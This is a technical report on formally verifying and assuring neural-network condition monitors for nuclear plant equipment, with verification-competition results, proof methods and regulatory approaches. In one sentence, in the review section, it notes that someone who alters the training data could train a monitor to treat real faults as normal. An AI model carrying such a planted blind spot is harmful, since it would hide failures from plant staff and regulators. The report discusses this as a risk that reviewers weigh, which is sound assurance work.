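Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the time window. A monitor that used only the latest seven readings would have 10 million cases if each reading had ten levels. With 100 levels, it would have 10¹⁴ cases, which would take about 28 hours to test at the same speed. If the monitor also rounded each reading to one of those levels before using it, the test would cover every possible input.

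*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists rounding inputs and densely testing the input space among the methods for simple aircraft systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) covers a related aviation method that checks a network's decisions across a complete grid of inputs. A pump monitor checked this way would lose the history it needs to detect a trend, and each case would still need a correct answer for comparison.

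### Published specifications for trained models

Aviation has gone furthest in writing such specifications, and the standard example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It consists of 45 small networks, each of which takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and outputs either a recommended turn or "clear of conflict". Its engineers wrote properties that the networks should satisfy. For example, a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Ladner and colleagues count ten properties, of which four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

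These properties are useful but far from a complete specification. For example, the rule about an approaching aircraft does not determine whether to turn left or right.

The closest published parallel to a pump monitor is a network from the aerospace company Collins that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical part, such as a bearing. The 2026 competition included three versions of it, with three types of property. A robustness property lets between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% and limits how much the estimate may change. A monotonicity property shifts the inputs steadily in one direction by 5% to 20%, because more wear should not mean a longer life. An if-then property requires the estimate to stay within a given range when the inputs are within theirs.

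*IPC Project ForMuLA*, an April 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins, describes applying formal methods to an estimator of this kind, which is used for bearings and supports maintenance on the ground. It concludes that the methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle larger models.

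The Collins engineers replaced each claim about all inputs with a narrower set of claims about the regions around individual test points, as *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) explains. The estimator could still misbehave outside those regions. The engineers left the question of how much is lost in the replacement for later work.

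Other researchers have chosen single properties with an obvious physical meaning. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, examined a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, where monotonicity matters greatly for safety. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) changes the model instead, estimating the remaining life of jet engines with a tree of rules that proof tools could represent exactly. It gives conditions under which the estimate stays in range and never rises as damage accumulates, but nobody has yet run a proof tool on the model. One rule sets the engine's estimated remaining life to zero once the estimated damage reaches a limit. This does not help with a failure that the inputs do not register, such as the tube leak.

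A property can also compare two models. One example by Alberti and colleagues requires two networks to give outputs within 0.125 of each other for every input in a stated range. This would suit a plant that retrains its monitor, because engineers could prove that the new version never differs much from the old one without defining a fault. The new version would also carry over the old one's errors. The competition's older property language could not express comparisons between networks, but the version released in 2026 can.

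### Does the missing specification make the demand unworkable?

Requiring a complete specification first would arguably amount to banning machine learning. People use it where they have examples but no rule for getting from inputs to outputs. If engineers could write a complete definition of a healthy pump, they could program that definition and would not need the network. Alberti and colleagues call functional specifications for images and text "often impractical—if not impossible", and say that research has concentrated on local robustness partly for this reason. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar point about machines that contain trained components. Their safety requirements rarely arrive as a complete formal specification, and engineers have to gather them from regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and people's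 expectations.

One reply is that a partial specification can still be useful. Cofer describes how engineers checked a Boeing collision-avoidance network against only a couple of simple expectations about safe flying. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

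Cofer also argues that the difficulty depends on the system. A network with a few well-defined sensor inputs, each with a minimum and a maximum, might qualify even for the most critical aircraft functions if its developers can justify the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. Networks that interpret images cannot yet qualify for those functions. Seven pump readings seem like the simple case, though a ten-second window turns them into 70 inputs.

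Some researchers propose having computers write the specification. *AutoSpec* (2024) generates specifications for networks automatically, and *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (2024) proposes learning the definition of correct behaviour from data. These methods may save much labour, but they suit a pump monitor poorly, because a definition learned from a faulty pump would include the fault. The 2026 proposal for using foundation models (large general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots) is more careful, because the models would only generate candidate requirements, which engineers would check for consistency and against evidence before relying on them.

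The objection is strongest for equipment faults and weakest for sensor faults. A sensor fault is simple to define as a reading that differs from the true value by more than a stated amount. To write the set of faulty inputs, engineers can take every window in the normal set and add, say, 2 bar to one sensor's readings. They don't need a simulator, and the task is a larger version of the hand proof. To write the set for a wearing bearing, they would first have to learn how wear affects the readings.

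Both kinds of monitor still need a definition of normal. An owner could define it narrowly, as the recorded windows plus a small margin, and have conventional code return "no valid result" for everything else. The code would then check every second an assumption that had been left unstated. But the narrower the definition, the more often staff would get no result, and a monitor that gave none whenever power changed would be of little use to them.

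## Can present verification tools produce such a proof?

Suppose engineers have defined a set of normal inputs for a pump monitor and a limit on its output. A verification tool then proves that the output stays within the limit for every input in the set, finds an input that breaks the limit, or stops without an answer.

The small pump network with 430 numbers is easy to check because it has at most 1,024 on-off patterns and is a linear formula within each. For each pattern, a computer can find the exact largest gap between a reading and its estimate using linear programming, a standard method. At a millisecond per pattern, this takes about a second. Larger networks have far too many patterns to list, so tools calculate bounds on the gap instead.

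### Bounds for a network of two units

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two units:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
output = a + b

The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that it is at most 1.2.

The simplest method computes a range of possible values at each layer from the ranges at the layer before. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the method puts their sum between 0 and 2, which doesn't show whether it stays below 1.2. The range is too wide because it includes the case where a and b are both 1, which would need x to be both 1 and −1.

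Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then a is 0 and b is at most 1. Every x falls into one of these cases, so the output is at most 1 and the claim holds.

A better kind of bound proves the claim without splitting. If a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then max(0, z) never exceeds the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). Here, a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x, so the output is at most 1. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, called linear bound propagation, in which tools substitute such lines layer by layer until they have a linear formula in the inputs, whose extreme value over a box is easy to calculate.

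Lines are not always enough. Consider a limiter, whose output follows x from 0 and levels off at 0.5:

output = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

The engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. The upper line for the first unit is (x + 1)/2, as before. The second unit is subtracted, so it needs a lower line, and any line α(x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 will do. The best choice, α = 0.5, proves only that the output is at most 0.75. If the tool splits at x = 0, both units are off on the negative side and the output is 0. On the positive side the first unit equals x, and α = 1 gives an upper bound of x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which proves the claim.

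In branch and bound, the tool calculates a bound, and if the bound is too loose to prove the condition, it splits one undecided unit into its on and off cases and bounds each separately. It discards every case that meets the condition and keeps splitting the others.

### Exact solving

Guy Katz and colleagues used a different method in 2017 with Reluplex, which extends the usual algorithm for linear programming. It searches for a counterexample while at first ignoring the rule that each unit's output must equal max(0, input). For the absolute-value network, it might try x = 0, a = 0.7 and b = 0.7, which gives an output of 1.4, above the limit of 1.2. Both units break the rule, since max(0, 0) is 0. Reluplex repairs such units one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases if repairs keep failing. Here both cases lead to a contradiction, so no counterexample exists.

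Mixed-integer programming gives each unit a switch s that can be only 0 or 1. For the unit a, with x between −1 and 1, the constraints are:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ s, a ≤ x + 1 − s

If s is 1, these constraints force a to equal x, and if s is 0, a must be 0. A general-purpose solver can then find the largest possible output. The tool that won the 2026 verification competition still uses this method for smaller networks.

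### Why splitting can take too long

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Ten units can produce 1,024 cases, and 50 can produce about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to check at a million cases a second. In practice, most cases are settled early, but no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Shi and colleagues note that calculating exact bounds is NP-complete, like many hard logic and scheduling problems.

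Verification gets harder as the input region widens. In a small region around one set of readings, most units stay on or stay off and need no splitting, but in a wide region most are undecided. Tools can also split the inputs, which works well when there are few. For a network with 70 inputs, like the NRC's detector, halving each input's range once produces 2⁷⁰ boxes, or about 10²¹.

*Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) describes how some tools stop at a set depth and return "unknown". The network may still be safe, because the bounds may have been too loose to prove it.

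### The 2026 competition

The annual competition for these tools had 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools and 24 sets in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases (94%), proving 1,982 claims and disproving 1,182 on a rented machine with one graphics processor.

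| Networks | Fitted numbers | Inputs | Average time limit | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 minutes | 62 of 62 |
| Electricity grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes | 68 of 69 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |
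| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs, with on-off arithmetic | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 8 minutes | 36 of 45, all disproved |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool solved every case for the network with 138 million parameters but only 62% of the cases for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers multiply signals together, and the result is harder to bound than max(0, z).

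Verification tools have become much better at the oldest problems. When researchers first checked ACAS Xu, cases took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases within about two minutes each.

A plant should not expect the 94% success rate, because the participants chose the problem sets by vote and nearly a third of the cases came from one set of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. Without that set, the winner's success rate is 91%. The organisers selected hard cases for six image classifiers, and the winner solved 38 of those 60.

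### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. The winner had one such failure, on a set of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94, and Agate, a newcomer, had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

These totals combine invalid counterexamples with false proofs, which are more serious. An engineer can catch an invalid counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof hides a real failure. Under the competition's rules, a reported proof stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

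The vision transformer set shows the weakness of that rule. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, 77 more than the winner, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The team that supplied the set had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and it warns that the set may not expose false proofs. ACT's 200 proofs may all be correct, but its scores cannot confirm that.

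Some results that counted as proofs weren't proofs. SobolBox samples many inputs and looks for the extremes of the output. Its developer describes its positive results as high-confidence but unsound, yet 204 of them counted as proofs. For some larger networks, another tool, NNV, can use a method that gives only a probability. An owner who submits a "verified" monitor would need to say which method produced the result.

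### The NRC detector's gates

The NRC staff built their pump detector from long short-term memory (LSTM) layers. Each unit in such a layer stores a memory value and updates it every second:

new memory = f × old memory + i × candidate
output = o × tanh(new memory)

The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current readings and its own previous outputs. The candidate is a proposed new value, which tanh maps to a number between −1 and 1.

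A unit of the form max(0, z) has two straight pieces, so a single split at z = 0 makes its bounds exact. A product of two varying numbers is a curved surface, so splitting narrows the gap between the surface and its bounds without closing it.

The gap can also grow from one second to the next. Suppose the gates f and i always add up to 1. The new memory is then a weighted average, so a memory that starts at no more than 1 never exceeds 1. But if a tool tracks only the range of each gate, 0.2 to 0.8, its bound after one second is 0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. After two seconds it is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.08, and after ten it is 3.68.

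*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) addresses the same build-up in simpler recurrent networks without gates. Its method splits units early in the sequence first, because a tighter bound there improves every later step. It splits only the units that contribute most to the answer, to limit the number of cases. Shi and colleagues extended branch and bound to the products inside LSTMs, and their work is part of α,β-CROWN. For curved functions the best place to split is often not zero, so their tool calculates good splitting points in advance and looks them up.

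DeepPrism, a specialised LSTM tool, encloses each product between two planes and chooses both together to keep the space between them small. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on handwritten digits, which the networks read in several pieces, or frames. The table gives the share of images for which each tool proved that the answer stays the same when every input value changes by up to 0.012.

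| Frames | Layers | Units per layer | Prover (2021) | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 1 | 32 | 14% | 53% |

Adding layers or frames made proofs harder, while widening layers made them easier. The NRC's detector has four LSTM layers with 384 units in total and reads ten frames. A tool would therefore have to bound 3,840 unit copies, one per unit per frame, each with three products. The largest network in the table has 512 unit copies.

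A proof for the detector may still be possible. DeepPrism's gains came within a few years of Prover. Dividing the range of each product more finely, into 16 rectangles, helped further, and Lin and colleagues proved 96% of images for the two-layer network at a slightly larger change of 0.014. A plant could also let a tool run for hours on each case. But nobody appears to have published an attempt on a detector of this kind, so the proof would be a research project with an uncertain result.

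An autoencoder adds a complication because its alarm depends on the difference between input and output. Suppose a pressure and the network's estimate of it both lie between 69 and 71 bar. Treating these ranges separately allows a gap of up to 2 bar. Linear bounds keep the input in the formula, so they could show, for example, that the estimate is always within 0.1 bar of the reading. Squaring the gaps to get the mean squared error adds more nonlinear functions, but the electricity grid networks in the competition also contain squares, and the winner solved all but one of their cases.

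### The closest real case

The owner could also choose a different network. The Collins Aerospace estimator, which predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part, reads a window of sensor data much as the NRC's detector does. It uses convolutional layers, which slide the same small set of weights along the window, and max(0, z) units in place of gates. The largest of its three versions has far more inputs than the NRC's detector and slightly more fitted numbers (262,000 compared with 252,000).

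Present tools handle this estimator easily. In 2026, seven of them solved all 62 cases, proving 45 claims and disproving 17. A script generates many of the claims around randomly chosen test points, so some false ones are expected. For each false claim, the tools give an input that violates it, and an engineer can judge whether that input could occur on a real aircraft.

Since Collins and EASA published their report in 2023, the estimator has become a routine test for verification tools. Ladner and colleagues still describe it as a use case for future avionics. A newer and much larger Collins problem has 1.8 million fitted numbers and 1.2 million inputs, and four tools disproved all six of its claims. There seems to be no published formal proof about a neural network for a nuclear plant.

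The cost for a pump monitor of the Collins type would be moderate. Suppose engineers draw a small box around each of the 14,869 recorded windows and ask a tool to prove that no window in any box raises an alarm. At 100 seconds each, this takes 17 days on one machine. To prove that the monitor also catches an error of 2 bar, in either direction, on any one of the seven sensors, they need 14 more claims per window. That adds 241 days on one machine, or about six days on 40. (The 2 bar is illustrative, and a flow or power sensor would need its own figure.)

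These times hold only if the tool settles every case, and wider boxes would make that less likely. The proof also wouldn't cover windows between the boxes, so the plant would still need conventional code to screen them out.

The 2026 competition also included a new set of 50 cases relevant to plants that retrain their monitors. The cases appear to compare pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure. The winner solved all 50, 46 of them by proof. Those networks have five inputs each, so the result is only a start for a monitor with 70 inputs.

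### Rounding

Engineers can calculate how far rounding moves the plant computer's answer away from the formula that a tool has analysed. In the common 32-bit format, each operation can be wrong by about 1 part in 17 million. If a unit adds 70 products that are each no larger than 1, the worst possible error is about

70 × 70 / 17,000,000 ≈ 0.0003.

That error, from a single unit, exceeds the 0.0001 allowed in the earlier claim about matching code, and later layers can magnify it. Actual errors are usually far smaller than the worst case, but a proof has to cover the worst case. In 64-bit arithmetic the same sum is accurate to about 5 parts in 10 trillion, well within the limit. A plant that checks one window a second has plenty of time to use the slower format.

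The verification tools also round their numbers. A tool can keep its bounds valid by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so that rounding only loosens them. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does this on an ordinary processor. Many tools run on graphics processors with 32-bit numbers for speed, and a proof that passes by a tiny margin there is worth checking again.

The competition's organisers could not fully remove the problem. They tested every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. If the network's output broke the limit only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to reject another tool's proof. They acknowledge that results this close to a limit may depend on numerical details.

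### Proof certificates

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A proof can be checked with a certificate, which is a record of the reasoning that a much simpler program can verify.

The proof for the absolute-value network is very short. It lists two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and a contradiction for each. In the first case, a = x and b = 0. A counterexample would need a + b > 1.2, and so x > 1.2, but x is at most 1. The second case is the same with the signs reversed. The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every x and that the inequalities conflict. It doesn't need to check how the tool found the cases.

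For a larger network, the certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality in each case. The checker multiplies the inequalities by these numbers, adds them and looks for an impossible result such as 0 ≥ 0.2. The small pump network has up to 1,024 cases, each with 40 limits on its inputs and 10 on its units, so its certificate needs at most 51,200 multipliers for each claim. The checker can use exact fractions, so the proof involves no rounding. The checker can also be short enough for engineers to prove it correct, as they would a trip program. Certificates for networks that need millions of cases would be much longer, though the checking would be just as simple.

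The competition does not require certificates yet. Ladner and colleagues point to three published methods for producing them and describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. For a safety-related monitor, a certificate would be more useful than a faster tool, because the regulator would have to trust only the checker, the network file and the statement of the claim.

### Tools and proofs written by AI

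Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, was written largely by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 cases with no recorded wrong answers. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, entered fewer sets, solved 1,378 cases and had 58 wrong answers.

If Vibecheck's 1,947 reported proofs were a fair sample, the zero-failure rule would give 99% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 420 of its proofs are false. This assumes that another tool would have exposed every false proof, which the transformer cases make doubtful. Certificates would largely remove this problem, because a separate program could check each proof regardless of who wrote the tool.

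AI has also made it easier to prove things about ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* gives 2025 success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, three languages in which a computer can check proofs about programs. The speaker expected these rates to improve quickly. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes an add-on that lets agents such as Claude Code choose and run more than 60 verification tools without manual setup, work that used to need a specialist. For a plant, the obvious use is to verify the conventional code around the network, which checks for missing readings, scales inputs and does the arithmetic.

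Combining this with a proof about the network is harder. Daggitt (2026) says in slides for a talk that just writing a network into a general proof assistant (a program such as Lean, for building and checking proofs) may crash the assistant. He says even small networks have tens of millions of fitted numbers. A pump monitor has far fewer, so size may be less of an obstacle. The practical approach is to have a specialised tool prove the claim about the network, check the tool's certificate, and use the result as one step in a larger proof about the system.

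Proofs that took less work would help most with retraining. Engineers could check the same claims on the new version, which would mainly take computer time. Some claims that held for the old version may fail or come back as "unknown", and engineers would have to deal with those before putting the new version into use.

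## What could a regulator accept without a proof of the model?

How much proof a regulator needs depends on whether the owner takes safety credit for the monitor, for instance by testing a pump less often. If the monitor only gives advice and the plant keeps all its tests and inspections, a missed fault leaves staff no worse off than they would be without it. The regulator then mainly has to check that the monitor cannot interfere with other equipment.

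Staff can still come to depend on such a monitor without anyone deciding they should. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) warn in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that people may assume a machine is always right and stop checking it. They also describe an AI system that analyses a turbine's maintenance data to find work the plant could drop. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor trips with it. Unexpected trips usually happen once every two years, so one more every four years would increase demands on the protection system by half, and the yearly chance of a missed trip would rise in proportion.

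### A valve that the plant tests less often

Check valves show how much evidence formal credit requires. Suppose a standby valve fails on average once in a million hours (an illustrative figure) and the failure stays hidden until the next test. A failure can happen at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If λ is the failure rate and T is the interval, the valve's average unavailability is

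λT / 2.

With quarterly tests, T is 2,190 hours and the unavailability is about 0.0011. If the plant tests only every 18 months, T is 13,140 hours and the unavailability is about 0.0066, six times as high. A monitor that promptly catches a share c of the failures leaves only the rest hidden, so to make up the difference it needs

(1 − c) × 0.0066 ≤ 0.0011, which gives c ≥ 5/6, or about 83%.

The failure rate cancels out of this calculation, so the owner doesn't need to know it, but does need evidence of the 83%. By the zero-failure rule, a monitor that catches 17 independent real failures without a miss shows it at 95% confidence. If the monitor misses one, it must catch 26 others.

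A shorter extension needs less evidence:

| Test interval | Unavailability without a monitor | Coverage needed to match quarterly tests | Failures to catch without a miss (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.0011 | None | None |
| 6 months | 0.0022 | 50% | 5 |
| 12 months | 0.0044 | 75% | 11 |
| 18 months | 0.0066 | 83% | 17 |
| 24 months | 0.0088 | 87.5% | 23 |

An owner can collect the failures by running the monitor alongside the quarterly tests, which will reveal any failures it missed. At one failure per million hours, 17 failures take about 1,940 valve-years, or 19 years at a plant with 100 such valves. If each of America's 94 reactors had 50 of them and the owners pooled their records, they would collect 17 failures in about five months. The pooled record counts only if the valves and the monitors are much alike, and ten failures from one bad batch of springs provide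 much less evidence than ten independent failures.

The required coverage also depends on how promptly the owner notices a failure and repairs the valve. If that takes a month on average, the required coverage rises from 83% to 94%, and the owner needs 47 failures without a miss.

Some failures may be invisible to any monitor. A standby valve that has stuck shut looks the same as a healthy one until water has to flow through it. The NRC's summary of the May 2026 public meeting on monitoring includes a comment that different kinds of failure need different sensors. If the valve sticks shut in half of its failures, coverage can't exceed 50%, and the table limits the test interval to six months however good the model is.

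### What 27 out of 27 supports

The NRC staff's pump detector caught all 27 of its simulated faults. At 95% confidence, this shows a coverage of at least 89%, which is more than the valve example requires. But the result applies only to faults like those 27, which did not include the heat exchanger leak that the detector could not detect. If one in ten real faults is also undetectable, the coverage that the test supports falls to about 81%, which is too low for the valve example.

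Simulated faults are still useful because they can expose a weak monitor before a plant installs it. The regulators CNSC, ONR and NRC are more pessimistic about testing in general. They write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance.

For a small frozen monitor this seems too strong. Testing it on seventeen independent real failures does put an upper limit on its miss rate, provided that future failures resemble past ones. The regulators have a stronger case when the target is demanding. To show that a monitor misses no more than 1 fault in 10,000, an owner would need about 30,000 recorded faults, more than any plant will ever have. The regulators are also right about models that keep learning after deployment, because their test results go out of date as they change.

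### Layers that do not depend on the model

The regulators see no way to measure the model's reliability, so they suggest getting assurance from the equipment around it. Conventional systems can limit the model's inputs and outputs, and an independent system can deal with the consequences if the model fails. The simplest technology that does the job should work alongside the AI, and sometimes it may make the AI unnecessary.

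One such layer is a model built from physics, such as Argonne National Laboratory's PRO-AID. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes its use on the purification system of a test facility that uses liquid sodium, a coolant for some advanced reactors. The system includes a cold trap, which cools the sodium so that impurities come out of solution and collect there. Engineers write equations for how the system should behave, calibrate them with plant data and work out the uncertainty. When measurements depart from the equations, PRO-AID calculates which fault is the most likely cause.

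An example with invented figures shows how it does this. Suppose the first symptom is an odd temperature, which has a 90% chance of appearing if the trap is blocked, 80% if the temperature sensor is faulty and 1% if nothing is wrong. The second symptom is an odd flow, which has a 90% chance of appearing if the trap is blocked and 1% otherwise.

| Possible cause | Chance beforehand | After the odd temperature | After both symptoms |
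|---|---|---|---|
| Trap blocked | 0.1% | 5% | 82% |
| Temperature sensor faulty | 1% | 43% | 8% |
| Nothing wrong | 98.9% | 53% | 10% |

To get each new figure, the program multiplies the chance beforehand by the chance of the symptom and rescales the column to add up to 100%. An engineer can follow every step and see how sensitive the answer is to the inputs. If the chance of a blocked trap beforehand were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the final figure would be 31% instead of 82%.

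A physics model and a trained network can monitor the same valve, with an alarm from either one triggering a test. If each catches 60% of failures and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%, just above the 83% needed. But both use the same sensors, so both miss any failure that doesn't show up in the readings. The three regulators raise a similar problem with using the same AI system at several reactor sites, because one error in it would be a common-cause failure across all of them.

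Another layer is the fixed code that rejects readings outside the operating envelope. If the monitor has safety credit, a rejection must have a consequence, and the natural one is for the plant to return to its old test schedule until the monitor works again. The last layer is the reactor protection system, which never waits for the monitor and takes no data from it.

### What engineers can prove about the fixed part

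The layers around a model are traditional software, so engineers can prove things about them. The sketch below schedules valve tests for a plant that wants to go from quarterly tests to one every six months:

```
once a day:
    limit = 180 days if the model gave a valid answer, otherwise 90 days
    if the model raised an alarm or the physics gap > LIMIT: limit = 7 days
    a test is due if days since the last test >= limit
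```

The model's answer can be "healthy", "alarm" or nothing valid, and the physics gap can be above the limit or not, which makes six cases. Checking them proves three properties:

- A test always falls due within 180 days of the last one.
- A large physics gap brings the test forward even if the model's answer is "healthy".
- If the model gives no valid answer, the plant is back on quarterly tests.

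The proof holds for any output the model returns, so engineers can retrain the model, or replace it with one from another supplier, without repeating the proof.

The 180-day property also limits the valve's unavailability to 0.0022, even if the model misses every failure. A regulator who accepts that figure needs no evidence about the model. Holding to the original 0.0011 would require evidence of 50% coverage, which takes five failures, all detected by the model. The fixed code reduces the number of failures needed from 17 to five, but the valve must be tested three times as often as the owner might have liked.

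This proof has gaps like those of the conventional proofs. It shows that a test falls due, but not that staff carry it out, and it assumes that the physics limit is sensible. The model must also run where a crash cannot stop the scheduling code, perhaps on a separate computer, and the code must treat a late answer as no answer. The sketch is stricter than an owner would want, because one bad reading on day 100 makes a test due at once. A few days' grace would fix that but add a few cases to the proof.

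### How much scrutiny does each monitor deserve?

Three nuclear regulators, CNSC, ONR and NRC, have started to sort AI systems into four regions of a chart, based on the significance of a failure and the amount of autonomy. A system that helps staff maintain safety equipment falls in region three, where a failure could matter greatly but people have time to check the output before they act on it. AI control or protection algorithms fall in region four, where people may not have that time. The regulators leave open how to quantify the risk in any region.

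An NRC report from February 2026, *On the Application of a Risk Informed Graded Approach for Advanced Condition Monitoring Programs*, deals specifically with monitoring. Iyengar, whose NRC branch researches reactor components, presented the report's four factors at the May meeting. The table applies them to two monitors. The ratings are illustrative and do not come from the NRC.

| Factor | Advice on leaking turbine drains | Replacement for check-valve tests |
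|---|---|---|
| Risk significance of the equipment | Low, and not safety-related | Safety-related and possibly high |
| What the monitor does (describes, diagnoses or predicts) | Diagnoses | Diagnoses |
| What a wrong answer leads to | A few megawatts lost | A failed valve that nobody knows about |
| Maturity of the method | Proven, if based on known physics | Novel, if based on a neural network |

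The same network could be in either column, because most of the difference comes from the equipment and from what the plant stops doing because it has the monitor. The NRC is also developing criteria for monitoring check valves and a framework for judging plans to monitor passive components, such as pipes, with machine learning. Iyengar says the framework covers autonomy, reliability and explainability.

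### A rehearsal of a safety review

The PRO-AID work was part of an exercise in which Argonne prepared a mock application and Sandia National Laboratories reviewed it. Vilim and colleagues describe a two-step review. The reviewers first decide whether the application is ready, using a scale called the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, which Steinmetz and colleagues published in 2025. The scale has four levels for each of five subjects, and the table gives the lowest and highest levels.

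| Subject | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Unknown | High confidence, tested with the end user, uncertainty well measured |
| Bias and robustness | Not considered | Tested continuously |
| Transparency | Black box | Users have an accurate mental model |
| Safety and security | Unknown | High confidence that nobody has tampered with it |
| Usability | None | Intuitive, and adapts to the user and task |

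The NRC staff's pump detector would probably reach the third level for performance, because the staff tested it on a specific task, but only the lowest level for transparency. The security subject includes a risk that a reliability calculation does not cover, which is that someone who can alter the training data can train a monitor to treat a real fault as normal.

In the second step, the reviewers questioned the applicant about the system's safety. They asked how accuracy changes with each input, what happens when a faulty sensor is removed, how the applicant chose the alarm threshold and the prior probabilities, when the model would need recalibration, and how the applicant had verified the physics-based parts. In the questions that Vilim and colleagues list, the reviewers never asked for a formal proof.

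Vilim and colleagues conclude that applicants would do more thorough work if they knew the criteria in advance, and that reviewers should look closely at how a plant would use the system day to day. They leave for later the task of working out how accurate an AI system must be, based on its effect on safety. The valve calculation does this for one simple case. A real calculation would also have to account for backup valves, shared causes of failure and repair times.

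The team expected to publish its report in early 2026. It had a draft to discuss at a symposium on 12 March, according to the agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. On 27 August, the report was not listed in the NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2026), where it might have been expected to appear.

### Why an explanation is not enough

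Britain's nuclear and environmental regulators ran a pilot sandbox, a trial in which developers and regulators work through a proposed use before anyone applies for approval, and reported on it in 2023. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, has since run an international version called RegLab, with support from regulators and technical organisations in Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States. In the first round, participants developed a mock case for AI monitoring of a running plant, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

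NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* gives the participants' main finding, that explainability alone is insufficient where safety implications are high. They still wanted explanations that an auditor can check and quantify, but they regarded independent layers of defence as the foundation. They also wanted assurance that the data were representative, since a large dataset may not be.

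LIME, a common explanation method, shows why they were cautious. Godbole and colleagues applied it to their network for coolant pump leaks. It varies the readings slightly around one case, records how the network's estimate changes, and fits a simple formula that ranks the readings by influence. An engineer who sees that a leak estimate rests mostly on the relevant temperatures and flows has good reason to believe it. But the ranking may differ in the next case. Nobody asks for an explanation when the monitor stays silent, either, and a missed fault is the most important failure for a plant that has cut back its tests.

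Participants recommended working groups on standards for verification and validation, the practical limits of AI use, and how layers of defence should handle the remaining risk.

### Are the existing rules enough?

The NRC now describes its existing regulatory framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that may need clarification. It began assessing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides in 2023, and published the result in October 2024. Its web pages have been changing "AI" to "super intelligence" since an executive order of September 2026, but the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms that both terms refer to the same technology. Matt Dennis, the NRC data scientist who worked on the mock review, told a meeting in February 2025 that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough", according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced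 requirements for AI* (2025). The agency was still looking at developing more concise requirements.

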